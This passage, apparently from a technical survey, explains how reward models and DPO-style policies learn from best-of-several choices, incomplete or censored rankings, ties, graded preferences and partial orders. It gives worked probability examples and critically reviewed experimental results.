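Ranking several responses at once may also remove some cycles rather than hide them. An annotator who sees A, B and C together may notice the conflict and settle on one criterion, since Tversky's participants believed that their preferences were transitive. A developer could check which happened by asking the same annotators to rank a set of responses and, in a separate session, to compare them two at a time. If cycles appeared in the pairwise comparisons, the rankings would have been consistent because of the question's format.

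## Best-of-several choices and incomplete rankings

An annotator who reads four responses and names the best has compared the winner with each of the other three, but has not ranked those three. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of feedback before InstructGPT used rankings. Annotators chose the best of four short texts, since reading a prompt takes effort and each extra response makes better use of that effort. The choices were noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best text about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and agreed with their hired annotators only 38% to 46% of the time.

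The format is still in use. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used it for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

### Splitting one choice into pairs

If four responses are equally good, an annotator picks any given one as the best with probability 1/4. Splitting that choice into pairs turns it into three wins, one over each of the other responses. If the three comparisons were independent, their joint probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Over the four possible winners, that adds up to only 1/2. The remaining 1/2 is assigned to outcomes in which no response beats all three others, which are impossible when the annotator picks a single best response.

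The three wins share a winner, so they are not independent. A response that has beaten one rival probably struck the annotator as better than usual, so it beats the second with probability 2/3 and, if it wins again, beats the third with probability 3/4. The probability of winning all three is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which equals the correct value of 1/4.

Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by modelling the choice directly. For a set S of responses, the probability that the annotator names w is

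P(w is best in S) = e^(r(w)) / Σ_{y in S} e^(r(y)),

which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

If this softmax formula is correct, splitting still leads to the right rewards. Annotators name A rather than B with odds of e^(r(A) − r(B)), which are the Bradley-Terry odds. But the split counts each choice too heavily. With four equal rewards, it pushes the winner's reward away from the others exactly twice as hard as the softmax loss does. By the measure used earlier for complete rankings, feedback on five equally good responses is worth the following:

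| Feedback | Pairs it orders | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 4 | 1.6 |
| Best two, in order | 7 | 3.1 |
| Best three, in order | 9 | 4.4 |
| Complete ranking | 10 | 5.4 |

Choosing one best response from a set is worth at most two independent comparisons, however many responses the annotator reads. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of whether preference data favour agreeable responses, splits 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs. By this measure, those pairs are worth about 4,700 independent comparisons.

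Both losses also assume that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the set. Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and the set also contains A′, which is almost identical to A. Annotators might pick B half the time, A a quarter of the time and A′ a quarter of the time. A model trained with either loss would then predict that B beats A 67% of the time, although the true figure is 50%. Developers often sample all the responses from one model, so near-copies are a realistic problem.

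A forced choice also doesn't show whether the winning response is good. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject every response. Rejection has a fixed reward of zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Annotators would then reject all four responses 83% of the time if each had a reward of −3, and about 1% of the time if each had a reward of +3. Without the option to reject, both cases would produce the same distribution of choices.

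### Training a policy on the best one or two

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) train the policy directly on such choices. They combine the implicit reward from direct preference optimization (DPO) with two models of how people choose.

The first is the softmax model, known in economics as the multinomial logit. When the data give only the best response, its loss is the one above with the implicit reward in place of r. When the data give the best k responses in order, the model uses only the first k factors of the Plackett-Luce formula and leaves the remaining responses unordered. With two responses, the method reduces to DPO.

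The second, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the rewards. It assumes one central ranking of the responses, and the chance that an annotator picks a response as best is multiplied by φ for each response in the set that ranks above it. With φ = 0.5, the chances for four responses are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, and the better of two responses wins 67% of the time. These chances are the same whether the gaps in quality are large or small. The central ranking rules out cycles, just as a scalar reward does.

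Under this model, the loss for a single-best choice counts how many responses the policy wrongly places above the winner. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no term with a sigmoid:

−log φ(x) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(w)),

where the sum covers every response y other than the winner w. They estimate φ for each prompt x from the randomness of the model's next-token predictions, so prompts with more predictable text get more weight. When the annotator gives the best two of five in order, the sum becomes

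4σ(r₂ − r₁) + σ(r₃ − r₂) + σ(r₄ − r₂) + σ(r₅ − r₂).

The order of the last three makes no difference. The sigmoid is steepest when two rewards are close and almost flat when they are far apart, so a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin has little influence on training. This protects against mislabelled choices but also makes large mistakes slow to correct.

To build the data, Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They kept the best one or two for choice training, and the best and the worst for pairwise training. The table gives win rates for policies that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

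| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 | 62.36 |
| DPO | All pairs from the top two | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 | 51.95 |
| Softmax | Best | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 | 64.64 |
| Softmax | Top two | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 | 64.01 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best and worst | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 | 66.28 |
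| Mallows-RMJ | Best | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 | 67.56 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 | 68.91 |

Tang and Feng's best method beats DPO by 12.8 points in raw AlpacaEval win rate but by only 0.7 points after the correction for length, so longer responses may account for much of the gain. Tang and Feng emphasize a raw lead of 19.5 points over the strongest baseline outside their framework, but they count DPO as part of that framework.

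Changing the loss also helps more than changing the feedback. Mallows-RMJ gains 8.5 raw points over DPO on the same pairs, and the top-two data add another 4.3. With the softmax loss, the top-two policy scores slightly below the single-best policy on three of the four measures, so adding the second choice does not help.

Splitting the top two into pairs produced the worst results of any trained policy in the table and took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for training on the choices directly. The pairwise loss itself may not be at fault. The top two of five responses imply seven pairs, and the longer training time suggests that each pair was a separate example, so the policy saw the same responses many times. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted for that reason until Ouyang and colleagues grouped the pairs by prompt. A version of DPO that does the same would be a fairer comparison.

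The results on Llama also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9%, while the four policies trained on best or top-two choices scored between 24.9% and 25.8%. On Gemma-2-9B-it, one of the other two starting models, Mallows-RMJ with the top two had a higher raw AlpacaEval win rate than DPO but a lower length-controlled one (55.64, compared with 58.01). On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the other, Mallows-RMJ with the top two beat DPO on both AlpacaEval measures, with a length-controlled rate of 29.57 compared with 23.32, but was level with DPO on Arena-Hard.

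Longer lists did not help much either. With Mallows-RMJ on Llama, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.17% for the best response alone, 53.01% for the top two, 52.59% for the top three and 51.08% for a complete ranking. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are harder to judge and therefore noisier.

### When unranked responses are not losers

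In these experiments, the reward model had scored all five responses, so every unranked response really had lost to the winner. But human annotators may not read every response. Suppose responses A, B and D are equally good and C is better, so that anyone who reads both A and C prefers C two-thirds of the time. Half the annotators read all four responses, while the other half stop after A and B.

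| Response | Named best by those who read all four | Named best by those who read A and B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 0% | 10% |

A developer who treats the unchosen responses as losers will train the reward model to predict that A beats C 64% of the time (35 to 20), when C should beat A 67% of the time, and more data will not correct this error.

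Shuffling the responses for each annotator would restore the correct order in this example. If annotators skipped C because it was long, however, shuffling would not help, and the reward model would learn to penalize length. It is better to record which responses each annotator read and include only those in the set S. Both of Tang and Feng's losses can handle sets of different sizes.

Comparisons can also be missing because nobody sampled the relevant response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, no response in the set reflected traditional values, or none emphasized economic and physical security. People who would have chosen such a response had to pick something else. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values made both kinds of response much more common.

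### Missing at random, or because of the ranking

Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) noted in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* that most methods for learning from rankings ignore how a full ranking became incomplete. These methods assume that the missing data do not bias the results. Comparisons are missing completely at random if the chance that one is missing does not depend on where the two responses stand in the annotator's ranking. This holds if a developer picks the pairs at random, and the recorded comparisons then have the same win rates as the missing ones.

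How comparisons are collected can matter even if annotators report every one honestly. In the earlier Plackett-Luce example, A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. One annotator might compare randomly chosen pairs, another might name only the best of the three, and a third might set aside the weakest and report which of the other two is better.

| Preference | Pairs drawn by lot | Winner against the rest | Top two only |
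|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| A over C | 80.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| B over C | 66.7% | 66.7% | 54.5% |

In the last column, C appears only when the annotator ranked it unusually high, so it looks stronger than it is. The ranking also determines which comparisons are missing from winner-only data, since they are always the ones among the losers. Under the Plackett-Luce model, however, omitting these comparisons leaves the win rates unchanged.

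### Positional censoring

Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, describe all of these patterns except the pairs drawn by lot with one model, which they call positional censoring. The annotator forms a complete ranking that the developer does not see. A rule then determines which pairs of positions the developer gets to compare:

| Type of feedback | Comparisons the developer sees |
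|---|---|
| Complete ranking | Every position against every lower one |
| Winner only | First place against every other |
| Top h | Each of the first h places against every lower one |
| Rank-dependent coarsening | All pairs within a chosen set of positions |

The last type comes from Fahandar and colleagues, and the annotator who compares only the top two is an example. Positional censoring also allows rules that none of these types covers, such as revealing the order within the top three and within the bottom three, but no comparisons between the two groups. The rule may vary from one ranking to the next. It can hide a comparison but never reverse one.

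Migali and colleagues require a correct overall order and a condition called strict complete consensus, but not a Plackett-Luce model or any other specific formula. Strict complete consensus means that if a ranking places a worse response above a better one, swapping the two and leaving the others in place always gives a more likely ranking. Plackett-Luce models with distinct rewards satisfy this condition, as do the usual Mallows models. The researchers also assume that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring.

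These conditions are enough to make the recorded majorities reliable. Suppose the rule reveals how second place compares with fifth. For every ranking that puts the worse response second and the better one fifth, the same ranking with the two swapped is more likely, and the rule reveals that comparison too. The better response therefore wins more than half of the pair's recorded comparisons. In the last column of the table above, the win rates are wrong but all three majorities are right.

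The researchers' algorithm, PIRATE, relies only on those majorities. It counts the wins for each pair separately and records an order once the lead is too large to attribute to chance. It then fills in other pairs by transitivity, and stops once it has the top k items in order. For any error rate δ the developer chooses, PIRATE eventually stops and returns the correct list with probability greater than 1 − δ. In the worst case, it needs close to the minimum number of rankings that any algorithm would need. Under a Plackett-Luce model with weights that differ by no more than a factor of two, finding the best of n items from winner-only feedback takes roughly n/Δ² rankings, where Δ is the gap between the top two weights. Asking for the top h items instead of only the winner reduces this number by a factor of about h.

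In a simulation with 15 items, Migali and colleagues drew rankings from a Plackett-Luce model and revealed only the order of the top three and of the bottom three. A simplified version of PIRATE, which treats every majority as correct, was the only method that recovered the true ranking. The methods that failed included an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the recorded pairs. When comparisons were missing at random, all the methods did about equally well.

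A smaller example from the paper shows how win rates can mislead. Items 1 and 2 are almost equally good, and items 3 and 4 are far worse, with 3 much better than 4. The developer sees only how first place compares with second and third with fourth. Item 3 wins nearly all its comparisons because it is almost always compared with item 4, while item 1 wins only about half of its comparisons with item 2. Ranking by win rate therefore puts item 3 above item 1. But item 1 wins about two-thirds of the rare comparisons between the two, so counting wins separately for each pair puts item 1 ahead.

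The guarantee has limits that matter for language models. PIRATE ranks a fixed list of items that many annotators have already ranked, while a reward model has to score new responses. *Robust Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings under Positional Censoring* mentions reward modelling as an application, but its tests on real data used film ratings and sushi preferences, where PIRATE was at most slightly better than the other methods. PIRATE also returns only an order and does not estimate how much the rewards differ. The guarantee assumes complete consensus, which rules out majority cycles, so it does not cover a group like the three annotators in the Condorcet paradox.

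The rule that hides comparisons must also not depend on the ranking it is applied to. Annotators might break this condition by naming a single favourite when one response stands out and listing two or three when several are close. *Learning partially ranked data based on graph regularization* (2019) allows for this by estimating how likely each complete ranking is to produce each kind of partial one. These probabilities cannot be determined from the data alone, so the method assumes that people with similar rankings leave out similar parts of them.

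## Ties and graded preferences

An annotator who finds two responses equally good must still pick one if the form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", and the developer cannot tell this pick from a real preference. A form with more options moves the problem to the training loss, which requires a winner. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 graded each preference as significantly, plainly, slightly or marginally better. For training, the developers merged the top two grades and discarded every pair with the other two. Other datasets keep near-equal pairs and still name a winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a two-response version of UltraFeedback. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois say almost the same thing and both scored 8.5 from GPT-4, yet the dataset records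 one as preferred.

Discarding ties removes the evidence that two responses are close. Breaking ties at random keeps the average result correct but adds noise. If two responses are equally good and half of their comparisons are ties, a developer who tosses a coin for each tie needs twice as many comparisons to measure the reward difference as precisely as one who counts each tie as half a vote for each response.

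### Two models with a third outcome

Write d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B). Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, the annotator perceives d plus some random noise and declares a tie if the result is within a threshold α of zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the probabilities in a form that suits training:

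P(A beats B) = σ(d − α),

P(B beats A) = σ(−d − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model of 1970 gives each outcome a weight and divides by the total:

| Outcome | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | e^(r(A)) | e^(r(B)) | δ · √(e^(r(A)) · e^(r(B))) |

Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible (α = 0 or δ = 0). With α = ln 3 or δ = 2, equally good responses tie half the time. The models then differ as the rewards move apart:

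| Reward difference | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A winning to B winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 16.5 |
| 2 | Davidson | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% | 7.4 |

In Davidson's model, the weights for the two wins do not contain the tie parameter δ, so the odds of winning rather than losing are always e^d, as in Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, a higher threshold makes ties more common and also raises these odds for the better response.

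Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list another useful property of Davidson's model in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*: it counts a tie as half a win. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards put the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Christiano and colleagues' method, a Bradley-Terry fit with half votes, matches the same totals and so gives the same order. Firth and colleagues also extend the model to larger sets, where an annotator may name several joint winners. A group of t joint winners has a weight of δ_t times the geometric mean of their values of e^r.

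A single tie parameter may be too simple. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that one value could not describe the ties across all pairs of chatbots, and instead models ties in each pair by adding a contribution from each chatbot. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice*, apply a two-step model to language-model judges. The first step models whether the judge mentions a feature when comparing two texts, and the second models which text wins on it. If the judge doesn't mention a feature, the model treats that as evidence that the texts are close on it.

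### What the shortcuts do to the rewards

Suppose that one of these models is correct, with ties half the time at equal rewards, but the developer trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the reward difference that would fit the data for a single pair:

| True difference | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, coin toss | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
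| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 4.50 | 5 | 2.5 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties leaves less data but does not bias the estimated rewards. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates every difference between rewards. Breaking ties by coin toss shrinks the differences under both models.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the shrinkage for the Rao-Kupper case. With ν = e^α, the learned difference is

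d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d)) ].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, and its size never exceeds log[(1 + ν²) / (2ν)], or about 0.51 in this example.

None of these distortions changes which of two responses has the higher reward. Where they multiply every difference by the same factor, as coin tosses do under Davidson's model with δ = 2, a developer can undo the effect by changing β, the penalty on policy drift. The Rao-Kupper distortions do not scale every difference equally. If three responses have true reward differences of 1, 1 and 2, the values learned after coin tosses are 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61. The first two sum to 1.54 rather than 1.61, so the scores around the loop of three responses no longer sum to zero. The data therefore have a small cyclic component even though the annotator's preferences come from a scalar reward.

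### Direct preference optimization with ties

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO, with the implicit reward difference as d. In the Rao-Kupper version, DPO-RK, the loss for a clear preference is −log σ(d − α), so the winner has to lead by more than in ordinary DPO to reach the same loss. The loss for a tie is

−log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α),

apart from a constant. It is smallest at d = 0, where the policy gives the two responses the same relative odds as the reference policy does. The Davidson version, DPO-D, also pulls tied pairs towards d = 0, but less strongly.

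The researchers built the ties themselves. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tie, so half of the training pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

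Adding these ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, made it worse on all three test sets. With the ties included, the two new versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but stayed closer to the reference policy. The comparison covered a range of β values, so a stronger drift penalty in ordinary DPO would not have produced the same result. The ties did not raise the best performance.

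The clearest difference was in how the policies treated new pairs. The table shows how often each could tell clear pairs from ties among Chinese-English translations, with β = 0.1. The last column gives the standard deviation of the implicit reward difference on tied pairs:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall | Spread on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% | 13.2 |
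| DPO, all pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, all pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 1.3 |
| DPO-D, all pairs | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% | 2.0 |

The first three rows use the Rao-Kupper formulas to classify pairs, and the last uses Davidson's. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs had an average difference of only 0.7 on ties, but individual differences were very large in both directions. It had learned strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. The ties in the test were constructed the same way as those in the training data, so the test does not show whether any of these policies would recognize ties declared by people.

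Guo and colleagues independently arrived at the Rao-Kupper version of DPO, which they call TODO. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties (pairs whose responses GPT-4 had scored equally). They report that TODO predicted preferences better than DPO, even on data without ties. The advantage on data without ties cannot come from learning about ties, because TODO then differs from DPO only in subtracting α from the reward difference. This extra margin may also account for some of TODO's advantage on data with ties.

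### Ties that language models label

Liu, Ge and Zhu also worked without human-labeled ties, which they acknowledge as their main limitation. They asked Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b whether the two responses in each pair of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of over 160,000 human comparisons, were equally good. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the data. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with a much higher share of ties, using either ordinary DPO or the Rao-Kupper loss, and had the model that had not labeled the ties judge the results.

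The Rao-Kupper policy's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. In that case, the Rao-Kupper policy doesn't change during training, because it starts equal to the reference policy, where d is zero for every pair and the tie loss is already at its minimum. DPO, however, learns from arbitrarily chosen winners. The test shows that training on arbitrary preferences does harm, but not that a policy learns anything useful from ties.

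For datasets without ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction based on their formula. On Pythia-160M, the corrected version of DPO raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best of three thresholds. On Pythia-2.8B, it beat DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. These gains may be real, but the theory does not explain them, because the correction seems to go in the wrong direction. It subtracts the bias, which is negative when d is positive, from the model's reward difference before computing the loss. For a true difference of 2 and a threshold of ln 3, the corrected loss would be smallest at a learned difference of 1.28, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 1.61.

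### Grades as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid a separate tie model by turning each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and training on

−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d).

A tie has z = 0.5, which again counts as half a vote. "Slightly better" might have z = 0.75, and the researchers suggest telling annotators that this means 75% of people would prefer the response. They assume that the grades are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, annotators with three options could say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The researchers prove that, under this assumption, finer grades reduce a standard bound on overfitting.

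They tested this on the Skywork comparisons, using a 27B reward model to estimate the probability for each pair and drawing grades from it. The figures are mean accuracies over five runs:

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench | Gemma-2-2B, RewardBench | Llama-3.2-1B, held-out data | Gemma-2-2B, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
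| Better, same, worse | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Better, worse | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |

On RewardBench, adding a tie option achieved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gain from using exact probabilities. On held-out data from the training set, the choice of labels made little difference. The simulated grades were constructed to be right on average, but human annotators may be less well calibrated.

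A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear trend from 0% to 75% ties, staying at 75% to 78% for Llama and 82% to 85% for Gemma. With only ties, it fell below 50%, because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same reward. Ties also made the models less overconfident. With 25% ties, Gemma's average loss against the estimated probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60.

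Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter to tune and predicts the probability of a tie, which a reward model does not need. They also doubt that it would extend easily to five grades. Their disagreement with Liu, Ge and Zhu is partly about what a reward is. Both groups allow that people who call two responses equal would split evenly if they had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu take the reward inside the Rao-Kupper model as the true one, so a Bradley-Terry fit distorts it. Liu, Pan and colleagues aim only to reproduce the share of people who prefer each response, and by that standard the Bradley-Terry fit needs no correction.

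### Learning the thresholds

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) answer the objection about tuning by learning the thresholds together with the rewards. They criticize earlier methods for choosing numbers by hand. For example, Llama 2's developers tried requiring reward leads of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four grades. Other teams multiplied the loss by a number for each grade or assigned probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.85.

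Their main model divides the line of possible reward differences into one interval per grade. The probability of a grade with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is

σ(b − d) − σ(a − d).

With three grades and thresholds of −ln 3 and ln 3, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper model. Adding thresholds at −3 and 3 gives five grades. At a reward difference of 2, an annotator would then call A much better 27% of the time, slightly better 44%, equal 25%, slightly worse 4% and much worse 1%.

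If the model can put every training pair in the right interval, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds without limit, so the researchers add a penalty to prevent this. They report matching or beating the hand-tuned losses on chat, reasoning and safety benchmarks. About 85% of predictions on held-out data were within one grade of the annotator's. This standard is lenient because it accepts a predicted tie when the annotator slightly preferred one response.

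### Ratings that sort items into tiers

Annotators can also rate one item at a time, which sorts the items into tiers such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), gives each tier a fixed band of predicted reward and pulls each item's prediction towards the middle of its band. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, which drops this requirement.

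At each step, R4 draws one clip of robot behaviour from every tier, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and minimizes the average squared gap between rank and tier. If clips from tiers 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The ranking step uses a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. The loss never compares two clips from the same tier. Kharyal and colleagues prove that with noise-free ratings, the reward functions that minimize the loss are exactly those that rank every clip above all clips from lower tiers.

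With simulated ratings on six robot tasks, R4 matched or beat RbRL and three methods based on pairwise preferences, and its final returns were significantly higher on four of the tasks. The researchers then ran a study with eight people, who gave 100 ratings per task and chose their own number of tiers, from 4 to 12. R4 learned faster than RbRL and reached higher returns on both tasks. This is rare evidence from human ratings, but the study was small and did not involve language models. One person's ratings, like a ranked list, can never contain a cycle.

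### Tied or incomparable?

Two tied responses, such as two equally correct answers in RewardBench 2's Ties domain, should have the same chance of beating any third response, but two incomparable responses may not. In the first section's example, the annotator preferred an improved poem A′ to the original A but could not compare either poem with B, a letter. A therefore lost to A′, while B did not. Developers can use such differences to distinguish incomparability from a tie.

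Many annotation forms do not record the difference. In Afsharrad and colleagues' setup, the middle grade covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure which is better". A tie loss then pulls together the rewards of responses that the annotator never called equal. Suppose the annotator always prefers A′ to A, and the developer records both A versus B and A′ versus B as ties. With equal numbers of each comparison and a threshold of ln 3, the best Rao-Kupper fit puts the reward of A′ 0.90 above that of B, and the reward of B 0.90 above that of A. It predicts that A′ beats A only 67% of the time. Without the two false ties, the model could fit that preference almost perfectly.

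R4's loss comes closer to handling incomparability, because placing two items in the same tier does not pull their rewards together. But it still orders any two items in different tiers. If A and B share a tier and A′ belongs in the one above, the loss pushes the reward for A′ above B's as well as A's, even though the annotator could not compare A′ with B.

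## Partial orders as a training signal

An annotator who prefers the improved poem A′ to the original A, but cannot compare either with the letter B, has given a partial order with one ranked pair and two unranked pairs. A developer can train on the ranked pair and leave B's position open instead of recording the unranked pairs as ties.

### Adding up the rankings that agree

The Plackett-Luce model gives every complete ranking a probability, so the probability of a partial order is the sum over all complete rankings that agree with it. Three of the six rankings of A′, A and B place A′ above A, with B first, second or last. Their probabilities add up to

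e^(r(A′)) / (e^(r(A′)) + e^(r(A))),

which is the Bradley-Terry probability for the two poems. B's reward cancels out, so this comparison pushes it neither up nor down. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, credit this likelihood to work by Ao Liu and colleagues in 2019.

With more than one comparison, the sum usually differs from the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose that A and B both beat C, that nobody has compared A with B, and that the weights e^r are 2, 2 and 1. Two complete rankings agree with this:

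| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/5 | 2/3 | 4/15 |
| B, A, C | 2/5 | 2/3 | 4/15 |

The partial order therefore has a probability of 8/15, or 0.533. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or 0.444. The product is too low because both comparisons involve C. If A has beaten C, the annotator probably thought C was weak, so B beats C with probability 0.8 instead of 0.667.

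Splitting the order into pairs makes the gradient too large, as it does for best-of-several choices. When all three rewards are equal, the split loss pushes C's reward down 1.2 times as hard as the joint loss does.

A developer has to deal with cycles before using this likelihood. No complete ranking agrees with a cycle, so a cycle has probability zero and an infinite loss. The model also still gives every response a single number, so it will predict a winner between A′ and B even though training leaves them unordered.

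### Too many rankings to list

The number of agreeing rankings grows very quickly. The table shows the case where every response in the top half of a group beats every response in the bottom half, with no other comparisons:

| Responses | Complete rankings | Rankings that agree | Subsets of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 576 | 256 |
| 16 | 20.9 trillion | 1.6 billion | 65,536 |

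The last column matters because Yamashita and colleagues compute the sum one subset at a time. Let H(R) be the probability of ranking the remaining responses R without violating a comparison. A response is eligible for the next place if nothing left in R has to come before it. Then

H(R) = Σ_{i eligible} [ w_i / Σ_{j in R} w_j ] · H(R without i),

where w = e^r and H of the empty set is 1. In the example, A and B are eligible for first place. After either pick, the other has a 2/3 chance of coming before C, so the total is 2/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 8/15. The denominator includes C even though C is not eligible, because the loss has to penalize the chance that the model would pick C too early.

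Many rankings share the same remaining set, and the algorithm calculates H only once for each set. The work can still grow exponentially with the number of responses, but remains manageable for the groups of 8 or 16 that developers typically sample. If every response in one part of a group beats every response in another, the algorithm can also handle the parts separately.

### Keeping only the clear-cut pairs

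An earlier method avoided the sum by training on selected pairs. In *RESCUE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain its answer. Each prompt had three responses from Llama-2-7b, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a person.

The researchers sorted the responses into groups by rule, without asking annotators to rank them. Human responses came first, then model responses with the correct label, then those with an incorrect label. They also tried two simpler versions, one that only placed human responses above model responses and one that only placed correct labels above incorrect ones. In every version they compared only responses from different groups, because even people find it hard to choose between two similar responses.

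The loss combines ordinary fine-tuning on the human response with a penalty for each pair,

max(0, ℓ(worse) − ℓ(better)),

where ℓ is the response's log-probability, adjusted for length. The penalty is zero once the pair is in the right order. The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would give wrongly ordered pairs no gradient, but the paper's description of training matches the version here.

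The table shows accuracy on the test set, first with about 2,000 training examples and then averaged over four training sets of 2,000 to 20,000 examples:

| Training signal | 2,000 examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human responses | 77.45 | 84.57 |
| Complete ranking by similarity to the human response | 81.01 | 85.15 |
| Complete ranking by GPT-3.5 | 82.20 | 85.14 |
| Human above model | 80.70 | 85.28 |
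| Correct label above incorrect | 81.97 | 86.34 |
| All three groups | 82.86 | 86.35 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the partial orders did better because a complete ranking is hard to agree on and adds noise. But the two best partial orders also used the correct labels directly. For the complete rankings, GPT-3.5 had to judge which labels were correct, and the similarity ranking did not use labels. The human-above-model partial order, which doesn't use labels either, averaged only 0.13 points more than the better complete ranking, so most of the advantage seems to come from the labels. Testing a complete ranking that put correct labels first and then sorted by similarity would show whether leaving pairs out helps.

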